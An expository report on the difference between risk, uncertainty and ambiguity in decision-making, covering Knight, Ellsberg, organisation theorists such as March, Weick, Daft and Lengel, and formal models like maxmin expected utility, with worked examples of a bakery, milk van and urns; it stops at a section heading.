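# Ambiguity and uncertainty in decision-making: when a signal has no single confident reading

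## What risk, uncertainty and ambiguity mean

Here, a signal is any observation, message or measurement that somebody takes as evidence about a situation, such as a sales figure, a blood test or a radio call. A reading is one account of what the signal shows and how strongly. Most of the theory of decision-making concerns people who can read their signals well enough but lack some of the facts, a condition organisation theorists usually call uncertainty. A smaller body of work, much of it from the study of organisations, concerns people who have facts but cannot decide what those facts mean, a condition the same theorists usually call ambiguity.

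The distinction matters because the remedies may differ. Someone who lacks facts can collect them, but someone with several plausible readings of the same facts may collect more and still find every reading plausible. The organisation theorists James March, Karl Weick, Richard Daft and Robert Lengel all built on some form of this contrast. Whether it holds up is an empirical question, but the terms need defining first. Economists, psychologists and management researchers use the same few words for different things, and in one case they nearly swap the meanings.

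### One fall in sales, three problems

Take a small bakery whose February takings come in 12 per cent below January's.

Risk means that the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Suppose the owner has kept books for twenty years. February takings fell by a tenth or more in six of those years, and trade recovered by Easter each time. Nothing else about the shop has changed. She cannot say whether takings will fall again next February, but she knows what can happen and roughly how often it does. She can order less flour, hold back some cash and treat the occasional bad month as a cost of running a shop.

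Now suppose that a supermarket with its own bread counter opened nearby in January. Everyone in the bakery agrees on the cause, but nobody knows how many regular customers have switched to the supermarket. A survey of a few hundred households would answer that question closely enough to act on. The bakery faces uncertainty, which means that the question is clear but the information needed to answer it is missing.

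In the last version there is no supermarket. The counter assistant thinks prices have been too high since the autumn. The baker thinks a new flour has made the bread worse. The owner remembers that the council closed the street for a week, and expects March to be normal. Each account fits the takings, but each would lead to a different action: cutting prices, changing the supplier, or leaving everything alone. A survey would be of limited help, because the three of them would write different questions and might read the same answer differently. A customer who calls the loaf "too dear" may mean that the price went up, or that the loaf is no longer worth what it costs. A recovery in March would support the owner's account, but if takings stayed low, price and quality would both remain possible explanations. This is ambiguity, where nobody can confidently choose a single reading of the situation.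 Weick uses "equivocality" for cases where several conflicting readings each look plausible, and many writers treat the two words as synonyms.

Schrader, Riggs and Smith (1993), in *Choice over Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Technical Problem Solving*, use variables to distinguish uncertainty from ambiguity. A person facing uncertainty has a mental model of the problem and knows which variables matter, but lacks some of their values. A person facing ambiguity has no model that seems good enough. They describe two levels of ambiguity. At the shallower level, the person knows which variables are relevant but not how they are related. At the deeper level, the person is also unsure which variables are relevant. The bakery staff are at the shallower level if they all agree that price, quality and passing trade are what matter and disagree only about how each affects sales. They are at the deeper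 level if none of them is sure that list is complete.

Schrader and colleagues also argue that the amount of uncertainty or ambiguity in a situation depends on the assumptions a person brings to it. In a coin toss, for example, a player who assumes that heads and tails are equally likely has a problem of risk. A player who assumes that the ratio of heads to tails is fixed but unknown has a problem of uncertainty, and can estimate the ratio by tossing the coin many times. A player who wonders whether the coin is bent, whether the thrower can influence the fall, or whether the coin might land on its edge has a problem of ambiguity, because the player is no longer sure which factors matter. They grant that the usual fifty-fifty assumption serves most people well, though a professional gambler may do better to doubt it.

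The argument is conceptual and uses worked examples instead of measurements, but it implies that classifying a situation takes judgment, which makes sorting harder. The bakery owner with twenty years of books has also decided that this February is like the other twenty, and she may be wrong if the flour changed in January. A problem can also have a good deal of both uncertainty and ambiguity, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. The bakery has both when nobody knows why sales fell and nobody has counted the customers.

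### Three ways a signal can be unclear

A signal may lack a confident reading because it is incomplete (the part that would fix its meaning is missing), contradictory (its parts or sources disagree), or unstable (its meaning or reliability shifts over time). All three also occur in cases of plain uncertainty, so finding one of them does not show that the signal is ambiguous. A rough test is whether more data of the same kind would settle the matter. The decision-maker faces uncertainty if it would, and ambiguity if several readings would remain no matter how much of that data was collected.

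A refrigerated van that arrives with a load of milk and a temperature log can illustrate an incomplete signal. If the log has a gap between two and four in the morning, that is plain uncertainty, since more readings from the same van would fill it. If the log is full but every entry is 38 or 39 with no unit, the temperature is normal for a fridge if the unit is Fahrenheit, but the milk has spoiled if it is Celsius. Another hundred entries would not show which unit is right. A glance at the instrument would, but somebody first has to think of asking about the unit.

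Contradiction can be just as harmless. If two stocktakes of one shelf give 410 jars and 430 jars, a third and fourth count will expose the mistake. But suppose a shop's door counter records more visitors than last year while its till records fewer sales. If both devices work, further weeks of counting would only repeat the disagreement without showing what it means. The prices or the queue may be putting people off, or schoolchildren may have started coming in to get out of the rain.

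A kitchen scale that drifts by a few grams a week gives an unstable signal, but anyone who puts a known weight on it every Monday can measure the drift and correct for it, so this is uncertainty. A bakery's complaint cards can become ambiguous. For years a card meant a bad loaf. Then the shop began to give a voucher for every card, and the number of cards doubled. Some cards still mean a bad loaf and others mean that the customer wanted a voucher, in a mix that may change again as more customers hear about the offer. More cards do not help an owner who cannot tell whether this month's cards measure what last year's did. A signal that seemed clear at the time can also become unclear a year later. In *Ambiguity in Organization Theory*, a review of the field, Cappellaro, Compagni and Vaara (2023) quote Weick's observation that events occur in a context that keeps emerging and changes the meaning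 of earlier events.

The most important words in the test are "of the same kind", because a different kind of data can resolve ambiguity. The missing unit was data too, but of a kind nobody had thought to collect, and the milk problem stopped being ambiguous once somebody found the right question. The test is also hypothetical. If the ledger that would answer a clear question burned last year, the owner still faces uncertainty, even though she cannot resolve it. Finally, the decision-maker has to guess what further data would do before collecting any, and a person already attached to one reading will tend to expect next month's figures to prove it.

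### How the words cross between fields

The oldest of the distinctions comes from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he tried to explain why firms make profits at all, when competition should push prices down to costs. He argued that profit can come only from hazards that nobody can measure. If a hazard's frequency can be measured, a firm can pool it over many ventures or insure against it, and the losses become another fixed cost.

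Knight distinguished three kinds of probability. People can calculate the odds for a perfect die without throwing it. They cannot calculate how many buildings will burn in a year, but they can tabulate past fires. For the third kind, which he called estimates, there is no valid basis for grouping cases. His example is a manufacturer considering whether to expand a factory, who does the calculations and forms an opinion but has no set of similar decisions from which to work out how often such opinions are wrong. Knight proposed calling the measurable cases "risk" and the unmeasurable ones "uncertainty", though he admitted that there is no sharp line between them in practice.

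On this account, the manufacturer's question is clearly whether the larger works will be profitable, but there is no way to put odds on the answer. Knight distinguished what people can measure from what they cannot, and doubt about what a signal means falls into the second category without a name of its own.

Later theorists, above all Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, thought they could do without the distinction between risk and uncertainty. They argued that you can infer the probabilities a person acts on from the bets they prefer, even for events with no statistics behind them. If those preferences follow a few rules of consistency, they argued, every uncertainty behaves like a risk. The best-known objection comes from Daniel Ellsberg. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he asked people to imagine two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Urn II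 holds exactly 50 of each. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100.

Most people said they did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred Urn II to Urn I for both a bet on red and a bet on black. No set of probabilities fits these answers. Red and black each have a chance of one half in Urn II, so preferring Urn II for both bets implies that each colour has a chance below one half in Urn I. Those two chances would add up to less than one, but they must add up to exactly one because every ball in Urn I is red or black.

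Forty years earlier, Knight had imagined almost the same comparison and supposed that a man who did not know the mix would have to act as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg found that people do not feel they have to. His evidence was informal. He put hypothetical bets to colleagues, many of them eminent economists and statisticians, and cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman in support. A minority preferred Urn I. When he showed people the inconsistency in their choices, some corrected themselves, but others, including Savage, thought it over and kept their choices.

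Ellsberg thought these people were bothered by the quality of their information about the odds, which he called ambiguity. It depended on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on how far the sources agreed, so a person with plenty of information could still face high ambiguity if the evidence conflicted. Economists since then have mostly used a narrower sense, in which the outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, and some of their models represent it with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. By the test given above, the narrower sense is a case of uncertainty, because anyone who could draw repeatedly from Urn I, putting the ball back each time, would learn the mix.

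Organisation theorists gave "ambiguity" a different meaning. March at first used "uncertainty" for the difficulty of predicting what an action will lead to, and "ambiguity" for the difficulty of knowing what one will want when the results come in. By 1994, in a passage that Cappellaro and colleagues quote in their review, he had widened ambiguity to "a lack of clarity or consistency in reality, causality, or intentionality". This covers situations that do not fit into exclusive categories, and histories that have no single comprehensible interpretation. According to the review, March and Weick held that more facts can reduce uncertainty, but only a better frame for interpreting the facts can reduce ambiguity. Cappellaro and colleagues reviewed 148 works and identified eight kinds of ambiguity in them. Information ambiguity, which is doubt about the evidence that goes into a decision, is the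 closest to the subject of this report. Vague goals, March's starting point, are a different problem, since the bakery owner may know exactly why sales fell and still be unsure whether she wants a bigger shop or a quieter life.

Benk and Sokol (2026) nearly reverse these meanings in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a paper on decisions made with AI support. They use "ambiguity" for probabilities that are unknown but knowable in principle, and reserve "uncertainty" for ill-defined settings, where nobody knows or can know the possible states and consequences. In their terms, the bakery with the supermarket next door faces ambiguity, and the bakery with three rival explanations comes closest to facing uncertainty. The match is not exact, because they define uncertainty as something that can't be resolved, and the three people in the bakery might yet work out what happened.

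The confusion over these terms is old. Lipshitz and Strauss (1997), in *Coping with Uncertainty*, collected fourteen definitions of uncertainty, risk, ambiguity and related terms from several decades of writing on decisions. A 1981 work by Anderson and colleagues appears four times, because it gives two different meanings for "uncertainty" and the same two for "risk". Lipshitz and Strauss used "uncertainty" for any doubt that blocks or delays action, and separated doubt caused by missing information from doubt caused by an abundance of conflicting meanings. This is the same as the organisational distinction, under other names.

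The table sets out which word each source would use for the three versions of the bakery.

| Source | Known seasonal odds | Clear question, answer missing | Several readings, no agreed way to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | risk | uncertainty, if there are no similar cases to count | uncertainty |
| Ellsberg | risk | ambiguity, if the odds are in doubt | ambiguity, if it lowers confidence in the odds |
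| Cappellaro and colleagues, after March and Weick | no special term | uncertainty | ambiguity, equivocality |
| Schrader and colleagues | risk, a label they find unhelpful | uncertainty | ambiguity |
| Lipshitz and Strauss | uncertainty | uncertainty (incomplete information) | uncertainty (inadequate understanding) |
| Benk and Sokol | risk | ambiguity | uncertainty |
| Usage from here on | risk | uncertainty | ambiguity |

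The usage in the last row follows the organisation theorists but keeps Knight's "risk" for known odds. In that usage, "ambiguity" on its own always means that no one can be confident in any single reading of the situation. "Ellsberg ambiguity" means the economists' narrower sense, known outcomes with unknown probabilities, even where the researchers who study it write only "ambiguity".

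## The case for the distinction in organisation theory

The organisational sense of ambiguity came largely from studies of universities. In the usual account of a decision, a person with a goal lists the ways of reaching it, predicts the result of each and chooses the best. The person is unsure about the predictions, and better information is the remedy. James March and the Norwegian political scientist Johan Olsen thought that people were unsure at every other step as well, and that seeking more information was often the wrong response.

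### Four places where doubt enters

In *Ambiguity and Choice in Organizations* (1976), March and Olsen described four ambiguities. Ambiguity of intention means that an organisation's aims are too vague or inconsistent to rank its options. Ambiguity of understanding means that its members cannot tell what causes what. Ambiguity of history means that people dispute what happened, why it happened and whether it had to happen. Ambiguity of organisation means that it is unclear who takes part in a decision, because people come and go and their attention varies. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where March taught, quotes the book's description of "participants who wander in and out".

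Suppose a primary school adopts a new reading scheme. A year later, test scores have risen, but fewer children borrow books from the library. Both figures are accurate, but staff who never agreed whether the aim was higher scores or keener readers cannot say whether the scheme worked. *The Plural of Goal*, a later paper on organisational learning, makes interpretation central to learning because results that conflict across several goals have to be interpreted before anyone can call them successes or failures. The staff also cannot be sure that the scheme raised the scores, because a new teacher arrived in the same term. Three years on, half of the people who chose the scheme have left. The head remembers it as an answer to poor results, while a colleague remembers a grant that the school had to spend by April.

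Intention and organisation mostly concern what people want and who takes part in the decision. Understanding and history bear more directly on signals, because they concern what the evidence shows. A disputed history also has lasting effects. According to Levitt and March (1988), organisations act mainly through routines, which rest more on interpretations of the past than on forecasts. If the school wrongly credits the scheme with the rise in scores, it can turn that mistake into a purchasing rule and keep following it after everyone has forgotten the scores.

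More evidence could still help the school. The staff could learn something about cause by comparing their school with a similar one that kept its old scheme. But somebody would have to think of doing this, and the staff would have to agree beforehand on which result they cared about.

### How the garbage can model works

Four years before the book, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, had asked how an organisation in this condition makes decisions. They used the term "organized anarchies" for organisations where preferences are inconsistent, members do not understand the organisation's methods, and participation keeps shifting. They thought the description partly fitted any organisation some of the time, and fitted universities more than most.

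The garbage can is an occasion for making a choice, such as a hiring or a budget round, into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. Cohen and colleagues treat problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities as four streams that flow more or less independently, so which of them come together depends heavily on timing. A solution can arrive before anyone has the problem it solves. They call a computer "an answer actively looking for a question", meaning that an organisation may buy one and only later work out what it is for.

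They turned the idea into a simulation with ten participants, ten choices and twenty problems, which runs for twenty periods. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods. Every problem requires a fixed amount of energy, meaning time and effort, and a choice requires the total for all the problems attached to it at that moment. The participants have 5.5 units of energy between them in each period, but only 60 per cent of it has any effect. In every period the program sends each participant to the open choice that looked closest to completion at the end of the previous period, and it assigns the problems in much the same way. The organisation makes a choice once the energy applied to it meets its current requirement.

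In a hypothetical example, a faculty committee is redesigning a first-year course with three problems attached: complaints about marking, a shortage of rooms and a quarrel over who teaches what. Under what Cohen and colleagues call a moderate load, each problem requires 2.2 units of energy, so the redesign requires 6.6. If all ten members work on it, they contribute 3.3 effective units per period and finish in two periods. Because they have dealt with all three problems, this is a decision by resolution.

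Suppose only four members turn up, each with an equal share of the energy. They contribute 1.32 units a period, so after three periods they have contributed 3.96 and still need 2.64. Then the budget comes up for decision, with nothing attached to it yet. It looks closer to completion than the course does, so the program moves all three problems to the budget together. The redesign then requires no energy, and the committee passes it without having settled the marking, the rooms or the quarrel. Cohen and colleagues call this a decision by flight. In a decision by oversight, participants with energy to spare make a new choice quickly, while the problems are still attached to other choices.

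They ran the program 324 times, varying the load, the distribution of energy, the order of arrival, and the rules on which people and problems could reach which choices. On average, one choice in ten remained unmade at the end, but 12.3 of the twenty problems remained unsolved. Only 40 per cent of choices resolved a problem. Under a light load, the participants had three times the energy that the problems required, yet 45 per cent of choices still went through by flight or oversight, so lack of capacity does not explain the low rate of resolution. In the runs with a hierarchy, flight or oversight was more common for important choices, accounting for 86 per cent of those that arrived early and 54 per cent of the unimportant ones.

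A decision can therefore be a poor signal of what the deciders thought. Anyone who reads the faculty committee's minutes will see that it approved the course, and may infer that it was satisfied about the marking. Cohen and colleagues define the meaning of a choice as the mix of problems that people discuss in connection with it, and that mix may change several times before the vote.

The simulation also has a good example of an ambiguous history. Cohen and colleagues matched its settings to different kinds of college and then imagined that money became tight. In large, rich universities, the share of decisions that resolved a problem fell from 68 per cent to 21 per cent, then recovered to 65 per cent as the market for staff adjusted. No president in the model did anything to cause the recovery, but Cohen and colleagues predicted a series of magazine articles over the next decade about how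 President X took charge of such a university and guided it to "peace" and "progress".

However, the model offers limited evidence for the distinction between ambiguity and uncertainty. Its assumptions came from seven studies of universities, and Cohen and colleagues grant that it does not fully describe any real organisation. More importantly, nobody in the model interprets a signal. It represents unclear goals only by leaving problems without a general ranking, and information only through the 60 per cent figure, which stays constant in the main runs. The model can therefore show how an organisation keeps making decisions without agreeing on their purpose, but not whether better information would have helped.

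Some critics think that the garbage can model exaggerates the disorder in organisations. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, in a text on educational management, notes that the supporting data come largely from education, and that even there the policy framework may stay the same while people drift in and out of meetings. *Ambiguities in organizations and the routines of behavior and change* also objects that rules about access and attention may sort the streams before they meet. The simulation gives this some support, since choices resolved problems 26 per cent of the time when any problem could attach to any choice, and 58 per cent when each problem could attach to only one.

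### Weick's account of equivocality

Karl Weick was more interested in how people arrive at a reading. *The Social Psychology of Organizing* (1979) models this process on evolution. People first act, and in doing so produce some of the evidence they later have to interpret, which Weick calls enactment. They then select a reading that makes what happened look sensible. Finally, they retain that reading, and it guides what they notice and do next time.

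The bakery from the first section illustrates the whole cycle. Takings have fallen, and the staff have three explanations. In March the owner cuts her prices, and takings recover. She concludes that the bread was too expensive, and when trade dips again in the autumn she cuts prices again. A year later she learns that the council's roadworks had diverted two bus routes past her door that March. The sales ledger was complete all along and has not changed, but she can no longer be sure whether takings recovered because of the lower prices or because more people were waiting for buses outside.

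By cutting prices, she also lost the chance to find out what March would have looked like at the old prices. All her later ledger entries come from a shop that she changed by acting on her own reading. She could raise prices again to see what happens, but by then the buses will have gone and some customers will have got used to paying less.

A complete record can therefore still be an unstable signal, because its meaning depends on later events and on the reader's own past. In a passage that Cappellaro and colleagues quote, Weick says that people can call on "all kinds of prior personal and societal history" to explain an event. An owner whose last shop failed because it was too expensive will read the ledger as a sign of a price problem sooner than a partner who once lost a business to roadworks. In hindsight, the owner faced plain uncertainty all along, because she was missing a fact, the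 bus diversion. In March, however, she could not see that gap, because nothing in the ledger indicated that information about buses was missing.

Daft and Weick (1984), in *Toward a Model of Organizations as Interpretation Systems*, make the point more sharply with a parlour game. In ordinary twenty questions, one player leaves the room while the others agree on a word, then returns and tries to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. The physicist John Wheeler described a version in which the others secretly agree not to choose a word. Each may answer as he pleases, provided he has in mind a word that fits his answer and all the earlier ones. In the example, the player eventually asks whether the word is "clouds", and the others say yes. He thinks he has discovered the word, but other questions would have produced a different one.

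Halfway through Wheeler's game, the player has a perfect record of every question and answer, and there is no hidden fact missing from it. Further answers end the game by building up the word. Each answer rules out words, so the players are not free to say anything they like, and the reading that emerges has to fit every answer so far.

Daft and Weick think that some organisations play the ordinary game of twenty questions and others play Wheeler's version, depending partly on whether managers believe that their environment is analysable. They cite two similar companies from earlier research by Francis Aguilar. Demand for the first company's product followed demand for petroleum, which followed population, car sales and fuel use, so its managers could forecast accurately from statistics. The second company was in an industry where statistical trends bore no relation to demand, and its managers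 relied on judgment and informal reports. The idea's weakness is that it starts from managers' beliefs. A company that has tried four statistics without success may be in an environment that no one can analyse, or it may not have found the right statistic yet.

Weick uses "sensemaking" for the effort to reach a workable reading, and its standard is plausibility. A good enough story lets people stop puzzling and carry on with what they were doing. That is useful when they would otherwise be paralysed, but a plausible story can be wrong. Cappellaro and colleagues note that many classic studies, including Weick's own on the Mann Gulch wildfire, trace disasters to misreadings or to a collapse of sensemaking.

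### Daft and Lengel's two kinds of ignorance

Richard Daft and Robert Lengel gave the distinction its best-known form. In the early 1980s most organisation theorists would have said that the purpose of processing information in organisations was to reduce uncertainty. In *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, Daft and Lengel (1986) kept that purpose and added a second, reducing equivocality. They took the idea of equivocality from Weick and their definition of uncertainty from Jay Galbraith, who had described it as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has.

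Their model of uncertainty is the game of twenty questions, which psychologists had used in the laboratory. An experimenter can calculate the value of each answer as the rise in the player's chance of naming the object. With sixteen equally likely objects, the player starts with a chance of one in sixteen. A question that splits the objects evenly raises the chance to one in eight, and after four such questions the player is certain, so a fifth answer has no value. The calculation works because there is a definite object and everybody knows what counts as a question.

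Daft and Lengel suggest that to reproduce equivocality, the experimenter would have to give the players partial or contradictory instructions, or leave them to make up their own game. Asking "Is it an animal?" would then be useless, because nobody has established that there is an object to guess, and the players couldn't tell how much an answer would help. They would have to talk among themselves and agree on some rules before anyone could start asking questions. Daft and Lengel thought that managers spend much of their time in this position, and cited Henry Mintzberg and colleagues' study of 25 decisions in support.

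They also put the contrast more formally, treating everything relevant to an organisation as a space with one dimension for each variable. Uncertainty is ignorance of a variable's value, while equivocality is ignorance of whether the variable exists in the space at all. A manager who doesn't know this month's staff turnover is uncertain. A manager who has never considered that turnover might have anything to do with late deliveries is missing a dimension, and measuring the other variables more accurately won't supply it.

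Ambiguity and uncertainty can each be high or low, which gives four situations. When both are low, as in a company with a routine technology and a stable market, managers can rely on standing procedures, schedules and regular statistical reports.

When uncertainty is high and equivocality is low, managers have many questions but know what they are and where to find the answers, so the right response is to collect and analyse figures. If more clerical staff are leaving, the company can survey them about their reasons. If customers are annoyed because stock keeps running out, the company may be able to use data on their ordering patterns to develop a formula for managing inventory.

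When equivocality is high and uncertainty is low, managers occasionally meet an event that nobody knows how to interpret. Daft and Lengel's main example is whether to acquire a company, Corporation X. The managers must judge whether it would fit the firm's strategy and organisation and achieve what they want. Daft and Lengel say that no data can settle this, so the managers can only discuss it until they have defined whether there is a problem and whether buying Corporation X is the solution. Another example is a dispute among engineering, marketing and production managers about which goals the company should stress. In such cases, managers exchange opinions in a structured way. One method is the Delphi technique, in which people give their judgments in rounds and revise them after seeing what the others thought. Another is dialectical inquiry, in which people argue for opposing plans from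 opposing assumptions.

The last combination, with both high, is typical of new industries, rapid technical change and product launches. Many events are unclear, and data could reveal a lot. Managers might commission a special study and then argue over what it means.

The examples fit the definitions less neatly than the scheme suggests. The managers considering Corporation X know to ask whether the combined firm would do better, and they could easily list variables such as debts, overlapping products and key staff who might leave. They lack the answer because it lies in the future, and Knight would have called that uncertainty. The case becomes equivocal if they disagree about what the purchase is for. Clerical turnover can also become equivocal, even though the company's question is clear. If most leavers write "pay" on the survey form, some may mean only that it was low for what they had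 to put up with from a supervisor. The company then can't be sure what "pay" means, just as the bakery couldn't with "too dear".

A more serious problem with the remedy is that people can agree on a wrong reading. In Daft and Lengel's account, managers reduce equivocality by defining or creating an answer together. This is reasonable for the company's goals, because agreeing on a goal makes it the company's goal. But if the staff of the dairy in the first section discuss their log of 38s and 39s and unanimously decide that the unit is Fahrenheit, their agreement ends the equivocality, yet the milk may still have gone off.

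As evidence, Daft and Lengel cited a study of faculty senate meetings in which equivocal issues led to more rounds of communication, and their own research, in which managers preferred to discuss equivocal messages face to face and to put clear ones in writing. Another study found that people pooled different interpretations, and made more statements about rules, when a message was equivocal. The finding about rules seems at odds with the conclusion that organisations prescribe fewer rules in such cases, although the people in the study may have been compensating for a lack of rules. These studies examined how people behave when the meaning is unclear, not whether that behaviour leads to better decisions. Later work on "media richness", the theory that came out of the 1986 paper, had to address that question.

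### Framing a problem as one or the other

Daft and Lengel write as if uncertainty and equivocality are already present in a situation and the manager's job is to respond correctly. Schrader and colleagues disagree, because people partly decide how much of each they face, as their coin toss showed. A longer example about a semiconductor factory shows the consequences of that decision.

About half the chips the factory makes are usable, though the figure falls to 40 per cent in a bad week and reaches 60 in a good one. The production manager has to plan output, and can frame the task in at least five ways, including two that leave out ambiguity. In the first, he treats the average as fixed and always starts twice as many chips as he needs. If he needs 1,000, he will get about 800 in a bad week and 1,200 in a good one, but he has almost nothing to investigate. In the second, he believes that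 he understands what drives the yield and lacks only current values, so he measures the quality of the photoresist (a light-sensitive coating), the complexity of the chips and the skill of the operators.

The other three framings include ambiguity. The manager may have the measurements but not know how they combine to affect the yield. He may know neither, or he may doubt that he has the right variables and start looking into temperature, humidity and dust. Schrader and colleagues say that nobody can know in advance which framing is right, though it may become clear afterwards that one gave a better result.

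They expect people to prefer the framing that suits what they already have. A manager who once improved a forecast by measuring operator skill will want to measure it again, more precisely. A laboratory with an expensive instrument will prefer questions the instrument can answer, and they cite a research team whose approach to a problem owed a great deal to its access to a wind tunnel. Tight control and narrow channels of communication have a similar effect, because they keep contradictory information from the person working on the problem. All of this favours treating a problem as uncertainty when it may be ambiguity. The opposite error occurs in some research departments, which have so little reason to settle on a model that they lose direction, miss deadlines and overspend.

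The framing then affects how managers can organise the work. Under uncertainty, a manager can write a detailed plan of who will measure what and by when. Under ambiguity, nobody knows yet what the tasks will be, so the manager can organise only the process, for instance by setting aside time for building and testing models. Mosakowski argues similarly in *Strategy Making Under Causal Ambiguity* (1997) that when a firm cannot work out why it succeeds or fails, attention moves from finding the "right" decision to managing how strategy gets made. She recommends calculated experiments that fall between random trial and error and a fixed plan.

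Schrader and colleagues offer these tendencies as propositions for others to test. If they are right, they pose a problem for any advice of the form "collect data under uncertainty, talk under ambiguity", because the person following the advice also decides which condition applies, and may well base that decision on which tools are at hand.

### How separate the two are

Daft and Lengel treat uncertainty and equivocality as independent for the sake of analysis, but concede that they are "undoubtedly related in the real world". An equivocal issue may need new data as well as discussion, and new data may need interpreting.

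The two frameworks disagree about whether a person can have low uncertainty without knowing which variables matter. Schrader and colleagues leave this combination out of their scheme because nobody can be sure of the value of a variable they have not identified. Daft and Lengel include high equivocality with low uncertainty as one of their four situations. They can do so because they count only ignorance of variables that have already been identified. By their measure, a factory whose managers have thought of two variables and measured both has little uncertainty, even if the yield depends on a third. An organisation's low uncertainty may therefore result from knowing a lot or from having asked few questions.

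It also follows that reducing equivocality can increase uncertainty. When the production manager realises that humidity matters, he understands his problem better, but he also has a new quantity whose value he doesn't know. A survey of how uncertain he felt before and after might record the improvement as a setback.

Cappellaro and colleagues reverse the order. They call uncertainty a precursor of ambiguity, and equivocality one type of ambiguity. This order makes sense when facts are scarce and people fill the gaps with different stories, but Cappellaro and colleagues say little about why it should hold generally. The factory manager, for example, has to settle which variables matter before he can find out their values. In practice the two probably alternate. Schrader and colleagues describe a problem-solver who starts with a rough model, checks it against a small amount of data, discards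 or refines it, and then gathers more data.

That sequence also counts against the strongest version of the organisational argument, that data can do nothing about ambiguity. A little data can often show that a model is no good, but it cannot supply the next model or settle which result people who want different things should prefer. A Bayesian would go further and say that doubt about whether a variable matters can itself be given a probability. Cappellaro and colleagues' synthesis is of little help in judging that reply, because it excluded studies of individual decision-making and formal models that did not deal with organisations. They began with 2,903 publications, found 698 in which ambiguity was central, and were left with 148 after those exclusions.

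### Ambiguity on purpose

March was never sure that people should try to escape ambiguity, although everything so far assumes that they would like to. He wrote in 1978 that an unclear goal "is not necessarily a fault in human choice to be corrected", and later stressed that vague goals make it easier to build a coalition. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg developed this into a theory of strategic ambiguity in 1984. He argued that people in organisations sometimes do well to be deliberately unclear, because people with different aims can then support the same loosely worded statement for their own reasons.

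A hospital board might announce that its new wing will provide "patient-centred care". The nurses take this to mean more time with each patient, while the finance director expects shorter waiting lists. Both back the wing, and it opens. If the board had specified one meaning, it would have lost the support of one side. Vague wording also lets an organisation change course later without anyone having to admit to a broken promise. Cappellaro and colleagues cite several more recent studies in which ambiguity helped to mobilise people behind a common cause or gave an organisation a strategic advantage.

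For the people who receive it, such a statement is an ambiguous signal like any other, except that somebody has an interest in keeping it ambiguous. The nurses will not learn what the board meant from more speeches. They might learn it by asking directly, but a board that needs both groups has good reason to repeat the same words.

The harm tends to come later, when the wing has to choose between long appointments and short queues. The disagreement that the slogan hid then returns, but by then the hospital has spent the money and each side believes it was promised something. Cappellaro and colleagues found that most studies of ambiguity as an ordinary part of decision-making report harm, usually because it delays or biases decisions. Sharkansky and Friedberg (1998), in *Ambiguities in policymaking and administration*, drew their cases from the reports of Israel's State Comptroller, the country's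 supreme audit body. The Comptroller stressed the disadvantages of ambiguity, while Sharkansky and Friedberg thought its effects were not entirely bad. Auditors have a particular reason to dislike unclear goals, because nobody can show that a ministry missed one.

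## Formal models of signals with more than one reading

The organisation theorists described ambiguity in words and cases. Since the 1980s, economists have tried to describe something close to it in mathematics, which requires them to state exactly what the decision-maker does not know. They can then check whether doubt about what a signal means behaves differently from doubt about the facts, or whether a Bayesian can treat both the same way.

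### One prior and one likelihood function

Bayes' rule uses a prior and a likelihood function. The prior gives the probability of each possible state of affairs before any signal arrives. The likelihood function gives the chance of seeing each signal in each state. After a signal arrives, the rule multiplies each state's prior probability by the chance of that signal in that state, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

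In *Hard-to-Interpret Signals*, Epstein and Halevy (2020) describe a bet on a "payoff urn" of ten balls. A fair coin flip determines whether the urn holds nine red balls and one black, or one red and nine black. The bettor wins $100 if a ball drawn from it is red. Before she learns anything else, her chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

She then gets a hint: the colour of one ball drawn from a second urn, the "signal urn", which holds the same mix of ten balls as the payoff urn plus N extra red balls and N extra black ones. The extra balls are noise, because their colours don't depend on what is in the payoff urn.

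Suppose first that N is 5 and she knows it. The signal urn then holds 20 balls, of which 14 are red if the payoff urn is mostly red and 6 are red if it is mostly black. The likelihood of a red signal is therefore 0.7 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. If the ball is red, she multiplies each likelihood by the prior of 0.5, which gives 0.35 and 0.15, and scales the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.7 and 0.3. Her chance of winning is now 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. The signal can mislead her, but she knows how often it does, so it is noisy rather than ambiguous.

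### A set of priors

The bettor knew that the coin was fair, but she does not know the ratio of red to black among the 100 balls in Ellsberg's Urn I. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986, published in a journal in 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that she has "too little information to form a prior" and so considers several. Under their maxmin rule, she values each bet by the prior that is worst for that bet, then picks the bet with the highest value.

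Suppose she thinks the chance of red in Urn I could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. In the worst case, a bet on red has a 0.4 chance of winning. So does a bet on black, since the chance of black is 0.4 when the chance of red is 0.6. With a $100 prize, each bet on Urn I is worth $40 to her, while any bet on the half-and-half urn is worth $50. She therefore prefers the half-and-half urn for both colours, as most of Ellsberg's respondents did.

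Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed the rule and proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if following it. Most of the conditions are ordinary, such as consistency in ranking. One of the less ordinary ones is that a person who is indifferent between two options never dislikes a mixture of them. If the bettor tosses a coin to decide whether to back red or black in Urn I, her chance of winning is exactly half whatever the urn contains. The mixture is worth $50 to her, although each bet on its own is worth $40. Under standard expected utility, mixing two equally valued bets cannot make them worth more.

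The result describes only her observable choices, so a wide set of priors may mean that she has little information, or that she has a fair amount and is very cautious.

A set of priors also leaves the meaning of a signal clear. The bettor knows that if 30 of the 100 balls are red, the chance of drawing red is 0.3. She has many priors but a single likelihood function, so the maxmin rule with a set of priors models only Ellsberg ambiguity. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, show that in their model the doubt disappears as she keeps drawing from a fixed urn. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* offers a rival model in which doubt about a fixed urn can last, because the learner updates only those priors that pass a test of plausibility.

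### A set of likelihoods

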